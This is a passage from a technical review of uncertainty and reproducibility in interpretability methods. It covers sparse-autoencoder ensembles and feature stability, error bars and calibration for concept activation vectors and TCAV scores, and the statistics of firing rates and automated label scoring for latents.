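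where $\bar c$ is the average decoder bias. The right-hand side is the output of one large SAE that contains every atom from every run, with each coefficient divided by $J$. (Classical bagging also resamples the data, which they avoid because storing several samples of this size is impractical.)

Averaging helps to the extent that the runs make different errors. If each run has mean squared error $v$ and the errors of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the average reconstruction has error

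$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.8$, eight runs would reduce an unexplained variance of 10% to 8.25%, and no number of runs could reduce it below 8%.

The combined SAE is awkward to interpret. Eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each, 64 of them active, combine into one with 131,072 latents, 512 of them active. A feature that every run finds appears as eight near-copies, each with an eighth of the usual coefficient.

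Boosting aims to reduce this duplication. The first SAE reconstructs the activations, each later SAE reconstructs what the earlier ones left over, and the ensemble adds up the results. If the first explains 90% of the variance and the second explains half of the rest, together they explain 95%. The SAEs have to run one after another, both in training and in use. Atoms in later SAEs describe the errors of earlier ones, so they may not correspond to features of the original activations.

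Gadgil and colleagues tested both methods on three language models, each with a different type of SAE. They report that ensembles reconstructed activations better and were more stable than a single SAE with the same number of latents and comparable sparsity. They measured stability by the highest cosine similarity between features across runs, and an ensemble can raise this score just by including features from several runs. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in one run, the chance that it appears in at least one of eight independent runs is $1-0.7^8\approx0.94$. The ensemble is less likely to miss the feature, even though each run is no more likely to find it.

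Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs without enlarging the dictionary. They pooled atoms from all source runs, adding an atom only if its cosine similarity with every atom already in the pool was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled atom reappeared across the source runs, used the 16,384 that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE, and trained it for about 2 million more tokens.

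The new SAE had few unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. On standard tests, the stable dictionary gave mixed results:

| Test | Ordinary TopK SAE | SAE from the most frequent features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
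| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing misleading correlations | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one concept selectively | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The final training also made some features less stable again. In one example, every selected feature had reappeared in at least about 30% of runs before this training, but some fell below that afterwards. Less reproducible directions therefore seem to help reconstruction.

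The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a modest number was enough, but with only four runs, a feature that reappears 60% of the time still has a 22% chance of appearing in all three of the others. Researchers who select features this way should measure their stability in runs that were not used for the selection.

### Why a stable feature can still be wrong

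A constraint can make every run learn the same wrong features by excluding the true ones. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are always present, each at a strength between 1 and 2. The activations then fill a square with opposite corners at $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. If an Archetypal SAE has two latents, no corrections and no bias, its atoms must point from the origin into this square. The only pair of atoms that can reconstruct every activation with non-negative codes points along $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Every run that reaches zero reconstruction error learns this pair, so the stability score is 1, but each atom is 27 degrees away from a true feature. More activations of this kind would not help, since none contains either feature alone.

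Some methods directly reward agreement between dictionaries. Song and colleagues mention mutual feature regularisation, a 2024 method that forces dictionaries to align during training. SAEs trained this way are not independent fits, so their agreement is weak evidence even of statistical identifiability.

Selecting features by how often they reappear can discard real features that are hard to reproduce. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, this rule would tend to drop all 20 of the true features they placed in one plane. In a follow-up, they took examples in which only one unstable latent was active and clustered what remained unexplained. This partly recovered the true features, so some unstable latents deserve further study instead of deletion.

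Rare concepts are especially at risk, because an SAE may already give them too few latents. Song and colleagues generated data from ten groups of 80 features and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. Their SAE had only 80 latents for all 800 features. The formula they fitted to the results would give the most common group about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two. They warn that judging features by consistency could lead researchers to overlook patterns related to minority groups or low-resource languages.

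### What stability is still good for

Defenders of stability accept that it doesn't guarantee truth. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls it a "bare minimum" for some uses, because a method can't reliably find the true features if independent runs find different ones. We can make this precise for a single feature. Let $v$ and $v'$ be its unit-length atoms from two independent runs, with average cosine $c=\mathbb{E}[v^\top v']$. Because the runs are independent, $c=\lVert\mathbb{E}[v]\rVert^2$. For a true direction $u$ of length 1, it follows that

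$$\mathbb{E}[u^\top v] \le \lVert\mathbb{E}[v]\rVert = \sqrt{c}.$$

If the atoms from different runs have an average cosine of 0.5, their average cosine with the true atoms can be at most 0.71. Low agreement between runs therefore rules out accurate recovery. Higher agreement raises this limit but doesn't show that the atoms are close to the true ones.

This argument applies to individual features but not necessarily to a whole dictionary, because spare latents can lower the dictionary's average stability. Making the SAE smaller or removing its unstable latents could therefore raise the average without improving the recovery of any feature.

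The other defence is practical. Song and colleagues point out that researchers share SAEs and their feature descriptions, steer models with individual features, and use features to explain larger mechanisms. Publishing the SAE's weights lets other people repeat an analysis with exactly the same features, however unstable the training was. But a conclusion meant to be about the network should also hold when someone trains a new SAE. Song and colleagues agree that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but ask researchers to measure stability when they make stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety.

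## Error bars for the direction of a named concept

When a researcher names a concept in advance, labelled examples largely replace the sparsity that an SAE uses to identify directions, and the training seed matters much less. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, fitted CAVs to a small network that predicts income and found that the classifier's starting point had almost no effect on how much the CAVs varied, while the choice of examples mattered far more. The error bar on a CAV therefore mainly reflects sampling, but first we need to know which direction the method would return with unlimited data.

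### Estimators that aim at different directions

Let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each group. The sample difference of means converges to $\delta$. Logistic regression is instead fitted to separate the two groups as well as possible. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, its weights converge to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which usually points in a different direction from $\delta$.

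Suppose the concept shifts only the first of two coordinates, so $\delta = (1, 0)$, and both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, which is 39 degrees from $\delta$. The second coordinate on its own contains no information about the concept, but it predicts the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times it removes some of that noise. Accuracy rises from 69% along $\delta$ to 80% along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the classifier's direction. A strong penalty on the weights moves the logistic regression direction back towards the difference of means, so the direction being estimated also depends on a tuning parameter.

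Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated variation a distractor and propose pattern-based CAVs to avoid its influence. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict each coordinate of the activation from the label $t$:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

With yes-or-no labels, this has the same direction as the difference of means. The formula also works for graded labels.

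To test it, they added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a vision network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to these changes than CAVs from a support vector machine (SVM), another linear classifier. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The comparison favours pattern-based CAVs, because a difference of means essentially estimates the average change when a concept is added. This average change is the right target for describing how the concept changes an activation, but not for detecting the concept.

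They also fine-tuned networks to stop relying on the timestamp. For ResNet-18, another vision network, accuracy on timestamped images rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based CAV, and to at most 60% with the classifier-based ones. But the pattern-based CAV also reduced accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

### Sampling error in a difference of means

With $n$ independent examples in each group, the estimate is $v = \delta + e$, where the error $e$ has covariance $(\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-)/n$. Assume that the noise is isotropic, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The expected squared length of the error is then $2d\sigma^2/n$. In high dimensions the error is almost perpendicular to $\delta$, so

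$$\cos(v, \delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}}.$$

With 768 dimensions, unit-variance noise in each dimension and class means 5 apart, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is $5/\sqrt{25 + 30.7} \approx 0.67$ with 50 examples per class and $5/\sqrt{25 + 3.07} \approx 0.94$ with 500.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Accuracy on new examples |
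|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 48° | 95% |
| 200 | 0.87 | 29° | 98.6% |
| 500 | 0.94 | 19° | 99.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 8° | 99.3% |

A probe can classify new examples almost perfectly while its direction is still far from the true one, which would be 99.4% accurate. Accuracy depends on the separation along one line, but the angle between the two directions includes small errors from 768 dimensions.

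Real activations vary much more in some directions than others. The expected squared error depends only on the sum of the variances, but the error is concentrated in the high-variance directions. Tokens from the same document reduce the error less than independent examples would, so the relevant $n$ may be closer to the number of documents.

A researcher can estimate the cosine without assuming isotropic noise by splitting the documents at random into two halves and fitting a CAV to each. If the two CAVs have cosine $r$, the cosine between the full-sample CAV and its unlimited-data target is roughly

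$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

In the example with 50 per class, the CAVs from the two halves have an expected cosine of 0.29, which gives the correct value of 0.67. Refitting on bootstrap samples and comparing each new CAV with the original would give about 0.80, which is too high because every bootstrap CAV also contains the original CAV's sampling error.

### How variability falls with more examples

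In many applications, examples of the concept are scarce, but random examples for comparison are easy to get. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore hold the concept examples fixed and study how the CAV changes as the number $N$ of random examples grows. They measure its variability as the sum of its coordinates' variances. For logistic regression, they prove that the CAV's fluctuations around a limiting vector become Gaussian and that its variability falls as $1/N$, under conditions that include the existence of this limit. They give similar results for the difference of means and for SVMs.

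Their experiments covered images, tables, text and models that combine images and text, with $N$ between 10 and 300. The $1/N$ rule fit best for the difference of means. For one layer of the vision network ResNet-50, they fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$. On these curves, going from 10 to 300 random examples reduced variability by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and 37% for an SVM-type classifier trained with hinge loss. A pure $1/N$ law would give 97%. The hinge-loss curve levels off at $b = 0.488$, so adding more random examples would barely reduce its variability further.

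Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for getting a stable direction, with as many random examples as the budget allows. They cite a 2025 comparison in which this method was about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They warn that the constants depend on the layer, the normalisation and the penalty, so researchers should measure them again for a new network.

In this setting, the direction can vary little between runs and still be inaccurate, because every run uses the same concept examples. In the 768-dimensional example, 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones give a cosine of $5/\sqrt{25 + 15.4} \approx 0.79$ with the true direction. Repeated runs would all give the same direction, 38 degrees from the true one. In further experiments, adding concept examples also reduced the variability, as the covariance formula predicts.

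### From a direction to a TCAV score

Testing with CAVs (TCAV), a method from 2018, uses a CAV to estimate how often moving activations towards a concept would raise the network's score for a class. Let $z_i$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation for input $i$. The sensitivity to the concept and the TCAV score for $m$ inputs from the class are

$$S_i = z_i^\top v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{S_i > 0\}.$$

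If the concept is "striped" and the class is "zebra", a score near 1 means that more stripes would raise the zebra score for almost every zebra image. A score near 0 means that more stripes would lower it for almost every image, and 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Each sensitivity is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, recorded as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an input has true sensitivity $\mu$ and its estimate is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The estimate is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$, going from 40 to 400 examples reduces the variance of the sensitivity by 90% but the variance of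 the 0-or-1 result by only 43%, from 0.235 to 0.133. If $\mu = 0$, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative at any sample size.

Averaging over more zebra images doesn't solve this, because every image uses the same CAV, so an error in the CAV can change many signs at once. The shared part of the error remains no matter how many images are averaged, as it does with averages of correlated SAE reconstructions.

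Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of TCAV scores often reached a plateau as $N$ grew, and they attribute this to inputs with sensitivities near zero. But the plateau depends on the estimator. In the same ResNet-50 layer, their fitted curves for score variance fell by 34% with hinge loss, 72% with logistic regression and 90% with the difference of means. A plateau that persists however large $N$ gets would require inputs whose true sensitivity is exactly zero. If sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, the share of inputs whose sensitivity could change sign shrinks as the CAV improves.

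### Replacing repeated runs with α-TCAV

The usual remedy is to split the random examples into $s$ batches, fit a CAV to each and average the $s$ TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this for stable scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) disagree in *α-TCAV*, because each batch gives a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They fit one CAV to all the data and replace the 0-or-1 count with a smooth function of the sensitivity, $\Phi(\alpha S_i)$. A large $\alpha$ recovers ordinary TCAV, and a small $\alpha$ moves every score towards 0.5.

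To set $\alpha$, they first compute the standard error $\tau_i$ of each sensitivity from the covariance of the CAV. For a difference of means this is simple. Project all the labelled examples onto $z_i$, and let $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ be the variances of the projections in the two groups, with $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples. Then

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}, \qquad t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}.$$

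This $t_i$ is the ordinary two-sample $t$ statistic with unequal variances. The score for a class is the average of $\Phi(\kappa t_i)$ over its inputs, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score responds.

Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ reproduces the expected result of $s$ batches. Given the CAV from all the data, the batch CAVs would scatter around it with $s-1$ times its covariance. A batch therefore gives a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi(t_i/\sqrt{s-1})$, which can be computed without fitting the batches. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their Gaussian model, the resulting class score has the same mean as the batch average and no larger variance. For a concept with no effect on a given input, the variance is about a third lower.

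The calibrated version uses $\kappa = 1$. With a flat prior on the true sensitivity $\mu_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\mu_i > 0 \mid S_i) = \Phi(t_i).$$

If an image has a sensitivity of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.5, TCAV counts it as 1. The calibrated score is $\Phi(0.8) \approx 0.79$, and the version that matches five batches gives $\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$.

The table shows their model's results for one input with $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$, 400 examples and five batches. The true sign is positive, so the ideal score is 1.

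| Method | Mean score | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV | 0.84 | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Average over five batches | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.151 |
| α-TCAV matched to five batches | 0.67 | 0.027 | 0.134 |
| Calibrated α-TCAV | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.113 |

Splitting the data reduces variance, as Wenkmann and Garreau found, but most of the benefit disappears once the error also includes the bias towards 0.5. Both versions of α-TCAV then do better with a single CAV.

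These results assume that, for a fixed input, the estimated sensitivity is Gaussian and its standard error is known. The central limit theorem supports the Gaussian assumption when there are many independent examples, but the assumption could fail with only a few dozen examples and long-tailed activations. Different images have different true sensitivities, so the Gaussian model doesn't describe the sensitivities of a whole class, and each input needs its own standard error.

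Even the calibrated score remains unstable for a neutral concept. When $\mu_i = 0$, $t_i$ has a standard Gaussian distribution at every sample size, so $\Phi(t_i)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, which is a third of TCAV's but does not shrink with more data. With a very large sample, an effect too small to matter can get a score near 1. Researchers should therefore report the sensitivity and its standard error alongside the probability.

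### Reliability diagrams and the choice of reference

A reliability diagram shows whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It groups predictions by their stated probability and plots the share that came true in each group. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

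Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 labelled examples. For each setting they drew 250 new samples. Nobody knows the true sensitivities, so they compared the scores with the signs given by a reference CAV fitted to separate data. When they fitted this reference by pooling all the birds with and without an attribute, the calibrated version had the best overall Brier score.

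They then built another reference by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results, which reduces the influence of species that often have the attribute. The points in the reliability diagram moved, and the more cautious version that matches repeated runs was generally more reliable. For some of the smoothed methods, the error in the class score rose slightly as the sample grew. More data made the estimate of the pooled CAV more precise, but the species-balanced reference was a different direction.

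In these experiments, the variance of the CAV along the gradients fell roughly as $1/N$, while the variance of the class scores generally fell more slowly. Schnoor and colleagues attribute the slower decline to the nonlinear score and the shared CAV. They also excluded inputs with an uncertain reference sign from their Brier scores, so the scores provide little evidence about borderline inputs, where a probability is most useful.

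### Bayesian concept scores and probes

Earlier Bayesian methods included uncertainty in the fit. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduced U-ACE, which estimates the importance of many concepts at once without labelled examples. It uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space, to score how well each image matches a concept's written description.

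U-ACE then estimates how well the network under study encodes each concept. Let $\theta_k$ be the angle between an image and concept $k$ in CLIP's space, and let $\cos\alpha_k$ be the best match to CLIP's scores that a linear readout of the network's activations can achieve. The concept's score and its margin of error for that image are

$$m_k = \cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = \sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k.$$

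A poor match shrinks the score and widens the margin. Finally, a Bayesian linear regression predicts the network's output from the concept scores. With a single concept, output $y_i$ for image $i$ and average margin $\bar s$, the estimated importance is

$$w = \frac{\beta\sum_i m_i y_i}{\beta\sum_i m_i^2 + \bar s^2/\lambda},$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants tuned on the data. A concept that is hard to read, or that hardly appears in the images, gets an importance near zero.

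Piratla and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two different image collections and compared the normalised importance ranks. The average difference between collections was 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. It was also 0.41 for a baseline that used human concept labels, so better concept scores alone don't remove the disagreement. Part of U-ACE's advantage may come from shrinking uncertain concepts towards zero, which makes explanations agree whether or not they are right. But its ranks were also closer than TCAV's to those from human labels, with an average difference of 0.09 against 0.13 on one collection and 0.11 against 0.41 on the other. These comparisons of ranks don't test whether the posterior intervals contain the right value as often as they should. The intervals also leave out error from concepts that CLIP represents poorly.

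Gaussian process probes, another Bayesian approach from 2023, return a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. In the simplest linear case, the probe's weights have a standard Gaussian prior and the labels have noise variance $s^2$. If the rows of $X$ are the labelled activations, the variance of the probe's output for a new activation $x$ is

$$x^\top\left(I + X^\top X/s^2\right)^{-1}x.$$

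This variance is small near the labelled examples. One hundred examples in 768 dimensions leave at least 668 directions with no data, where the variance stays at its prior value. If a new activation differs from a familiar one only by a large component in such a direction, a logistic regression with a squared penalty gives the same probability for both, because its weights have no component there. The Gaussian process probe's uncertainty increases, by an amount that depends on the prior, so its probabilities still need testing.

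### Checking calibration on held-out data

An ordinary probe usually estimates the probability that a new input has the concept. With 100 examples in 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then keeps increasing its weights, and its predicted probabilities on the training data approach 0 and 1, even though the probe might classify only 95% of new inputs correctly.

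To correct this, a researcher can keep the direction $v$ fixed and fit two numbers on a separate calibration set, so that the probability is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,v^\top x + b)}}.$$

The reliability diagram is computed on a third set, used for neither step. All tokens from one document should go into the same set, or the test will be too easy. The groups in the diagram also need error bars. If the probe assigns a probability of 80% to each of 40 independent inputs, the observed share with the concept has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so an observed 72% is no evidence of poor calibration.

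A good diagram applies only to inputs like those in the test set. Suppose half the test documents contain the concept, and the concept is present in 90% of the documents to which the probe assigns a probability of 90%. In a new collection where only 1% of documents contain the concept, the odds fall from 9 to $9 \times 0.01/0.99 \approx 0.09$, so the same output corresponds to a probability of about 8%. If nothing else has changed, the researcher can correct the probabilities by rescaling the odds in this way.

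A change in how other features vary is harder to fix. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier along $(1, -0.8)$ was 80% accurate because the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.8. If that correlation disappears in new text, the classifier's accuracy falls to 65%, while the difference of means stays at 69%. The classifier's probabilities would still reflect the old correlation. Detecting this mismatch requires labelled examples from the new text, since a reliability diagram from the old text can't show it.

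The direction may also fail to transfer between datasets. Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2023 work in which CAVs for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different datasets. An interval from resampling one dataset leaves out this variation. A simple check is to fit the CAV on each of several sources, such as news, forums and textbooks, and test it on the others.

### Decodable concepts and concepts the network uses

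Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether activations encode a concept from whether the network uses it. Held-out accuracy is evidence only about the first. If a probe classifies 190 of 200 independent documents correctly, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%. This supports the claim that a linear readout can detect the concept, but the same might be true of a network with random weights.

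Sensitivity is closer to the second question, but its value depends on the chosen direction. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the network's output depends only on the second coordinate, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The concept shifts only the first coordinate and so has no effect on the output. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, but the classifier's direction gives $-0.8$. With unlimited data, the standard error of the classifier's estimate vanishes and its calibrated score is 0, which wrongly suggests that the concept certainly lowers the output. Pahde and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation, where the sensitivity from a classifier-based CAV changed with the angle of the distractor even though the network ignored the concept.

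Even along the right direction, a sensitivity describes only the effect of a small, hypothetical change in the activation. The activations may never change that way on their own, and a larger change may have a different effect. A 0.99 probability that a sensitivity is positive therefore describes only a gradient and a CAV. Finding out whether the network relies on the concept requires intervening on its activations.

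## Summarising a feature over many inputs

A CAV has a name from the start, but an SAE latent initially has only an activation for each token in a corpus. Researchers usually summarise these activations with a firing rate, a label and a score. The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The label is a short description, usually written by a language model from some of the text that activates the latent. The score measures how well the label predicts where the latent fires in other text. All three depend on the sample of text, and the label and score also depend on a language model's judgement.

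### Firing rates and thresholds

A latent can take tiny positive values, so its firing rate depends on the threshold for firing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used suite of eight tests for SAEs. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench's labelling test counts a latent as firing in a passage if its activation exceeds 1% of the highest value in a set of top passages. A single extreme value can therefore raise the threshold. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a latent for monetary values with an activation of 156.0 on the marker that opens a text. If that token set the maximum, any activation below 1.56 would count as not firing, though SAEBench excludes such markers.

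Definitions of a dead latent also vary. Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off, while Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead only if it never fired over ten million tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is dead by the first definition but not the second, since it would fire about 100 times in ten million tokens. A latent that never fires in the sample may still have a nonzero firing rate. If the ten million tokens are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3 in ten million.

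A firing rate can also show that a label is bad. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found a latent that fires on more than 96% of tokens, although its public label is about climate change. The label might fit the latent's strongest activations, but it can't describe most of the latent's activity.

### Tokens from the same document

Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, so a latent that fires on one is more likely to fire on another. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents of $m = 100$ tokens each, and firing on two tokens from the same document has a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$. The $n = 10{,}000$ tokens then carry as much information about the firing rate as

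$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.05} \approx 1{,}700$$

independent tokens. If the latent fires on 2% of tokens, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.14, and the 95% interval widens from 1.7–2.3% to 1.3–2.7%.

Sampling more tokens from the same documents adds little information. Doubling each passage to 200 tokens raises the effective sample size from about 1,700 to 1,800, while doubling the number of documents raises it to 3,400. The correlation between tokens in the same document also differs between latents. A latent for legal prose may stay active throughout a contract, whereas a latent for a common punctuation mark may fire at a similar rate in every document.

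The bootstrap can account for this dependence without an estimate of $\rho$ if it resamples whole documents. The researcher draws 100 documents with replacement, keeps all their tokens and recomputes the firing rate. After many repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the standard error. Resampling individual tokens would give the misleading 0.14. The method becomes unreliable for rare latents, and the only real remedy is to collect more documents. For example, if a latent fires in only three of the 100 documents, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of those three.

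### Labels from the strongest activations

Researchers have traditionally labelled a neuron or latent by reading the text that activates it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran four collections of text through BERT, an early transformer, and recorded one final-layer activation vector per sentence. In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

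Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both found a pattern in the ten sentences that most strongly activated the neuron for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of the data. The corpora occupy different regions of activation space, so the most strongly activating sentences in each corpus come from different regions. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble each other, so the extreme points in almost any direction will appear to share a theme. They found some patterns that held across corpora, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

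SAE latents are sparser than BERT's neurons and often easier to interpret, but their strongest activations can still be unrepresentative. If a latent fires on 0.5% of the tokens in a corpus of two million, the 20 strongest examples make up only 0.2% of its 10,000 activations. Templeton and colleagues found that their latents became less specific as activation weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. They point out that strong activations have the most effect on the network's behaviour, which is a good reason to describe them accurately. But a label based on strong activations describes only those activations, and the researcher should say so.

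### Sampling weaker activations

A better sample includes activations of every strength. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) wrote each label from 40 examples, four from each tenth of the activation distribution. Since each tenth contains the same number of activations, the sample represents the latent's overall activity. SAEBench uses ten of the strongest examples and five more chosen with probability proportional to activation, so its labels are still weighted towards strong activations.

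*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) provides some evidence that examples that are too narrow produce labels that are too specific. It trained a model to write text that activates a given direction, then labelled 512 latents using the generated texts that activated them most strongly. A judge using these labels recognised 38% of held-out passages that activated the latents, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus examples. The labels from generated text were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the latent, which suggests that they were too specific. However, activation strength may not explain the whole difference, since the generated texts were also artificial.

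Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and check whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a latent labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. None of the new text activated it. A label about the programming language Dart worked much better. This is one of two examples chosen to promote a new labelling method, so it doesn't show how often public labels fail. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) make such tests part of labelling. Their agent proposes competing labels, tests them on targeted prompts and revises them. They report better results than from labels written in one attempt.

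Researchers still need several corpora, because a sample of web text doesn't show how the latent behaves on medical records, even if it covers every activation level. They can repeat the sampling within each corpus and keep separate labels if the results differ.

### How a model scores a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for writing and scoring labels, and most later scoring methods build on it. In a detection test, a language model reads the label and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. SAEBench uses 14 passages per latent: two with the strongest activations, two chosen in proportion to activation and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

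If the latent is rare, probably none of the ten random passages will activate it. A judge that always answered "none" would then score $10/14 \approx 0.71$. Opposite errors can also produce the same score. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted passages that would activate the latent in a corpus where 1% of passages do.

| Label | Activating passages accepted, of 4 | Other passages accepted, of 10 | Score | Correct acceptances in the corpus |
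|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | None accepted |
| Too narrow | 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Too broad | 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 5% |

The broad label looks acceptable in the test because activating passages are much more common there than in ordinary text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes checks for missing labels, extra labels, and the effect of this kind of imbalance. A simple improvement is to report the two error rates separately, then recalculate the share of acceptances that are correct for the corpus of interest.

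Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies both the right passages and the right tokens within them. The judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is correct. A vague label can still score well. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent that fired on phrases such as "said in a statement" received a label about structural elements in discourse. The label scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. The evaluation took its activating passages only from the stronger half of activations, so these scores don't measure how well the label fits weak activations.

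In an older method, the model predicts the strength of the activation at each token. Cui and colleagues describe a version that uses five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, and scores the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A high correlation can come largely from telling the two groups apart, even if the model predicts little of the variation within them.

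Intruder detection needs no label. A judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports accuracy separately for each tenth of the activation distribution, so readers can see poor results on weak activations.

### How precise one latent's score is

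Fourteen passages are too few to score a single label precisely. If the judge gets 12 right, the score is 0.86, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.98. Averaging over 1,000 latents gives a precise score for the SAE, but leaves each latent's score as uncertain as before.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used more trials to study latents from a model of molecular structure. Each latent had between 24 and 54 intruder trials, with a median of 42. With 42 trials, the estimated accuracy for a latent has a standard error of 0.08 if the true accuracy is 0.5. The judge did significantly better than guessing at the 5% level on 61 of the 141 latents, but 14 correct answers out of 42 are enough to pass that test. The paper therefore counts a latent as interpretable only if the judge is right at least half the time.

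More trials don't remove the judge's systematic errors. They also can't show that the latent reflects something the network learned, because latents from random networks can also score well. Even a good label doesn't guarantee that the latent fires whenever the concept is present.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this last property directly. They gave a language model 15 examples of text that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

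Ten texts per latent is a small sample. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still measure at or below one half by chance, but almost none would measure at or below a fifth. The 23 latents at or below a fifth are therefore the stronger evidence. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare or needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the sample from this SAE, so the results may not apply to the excluded latents.

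### Screening thousands of latents

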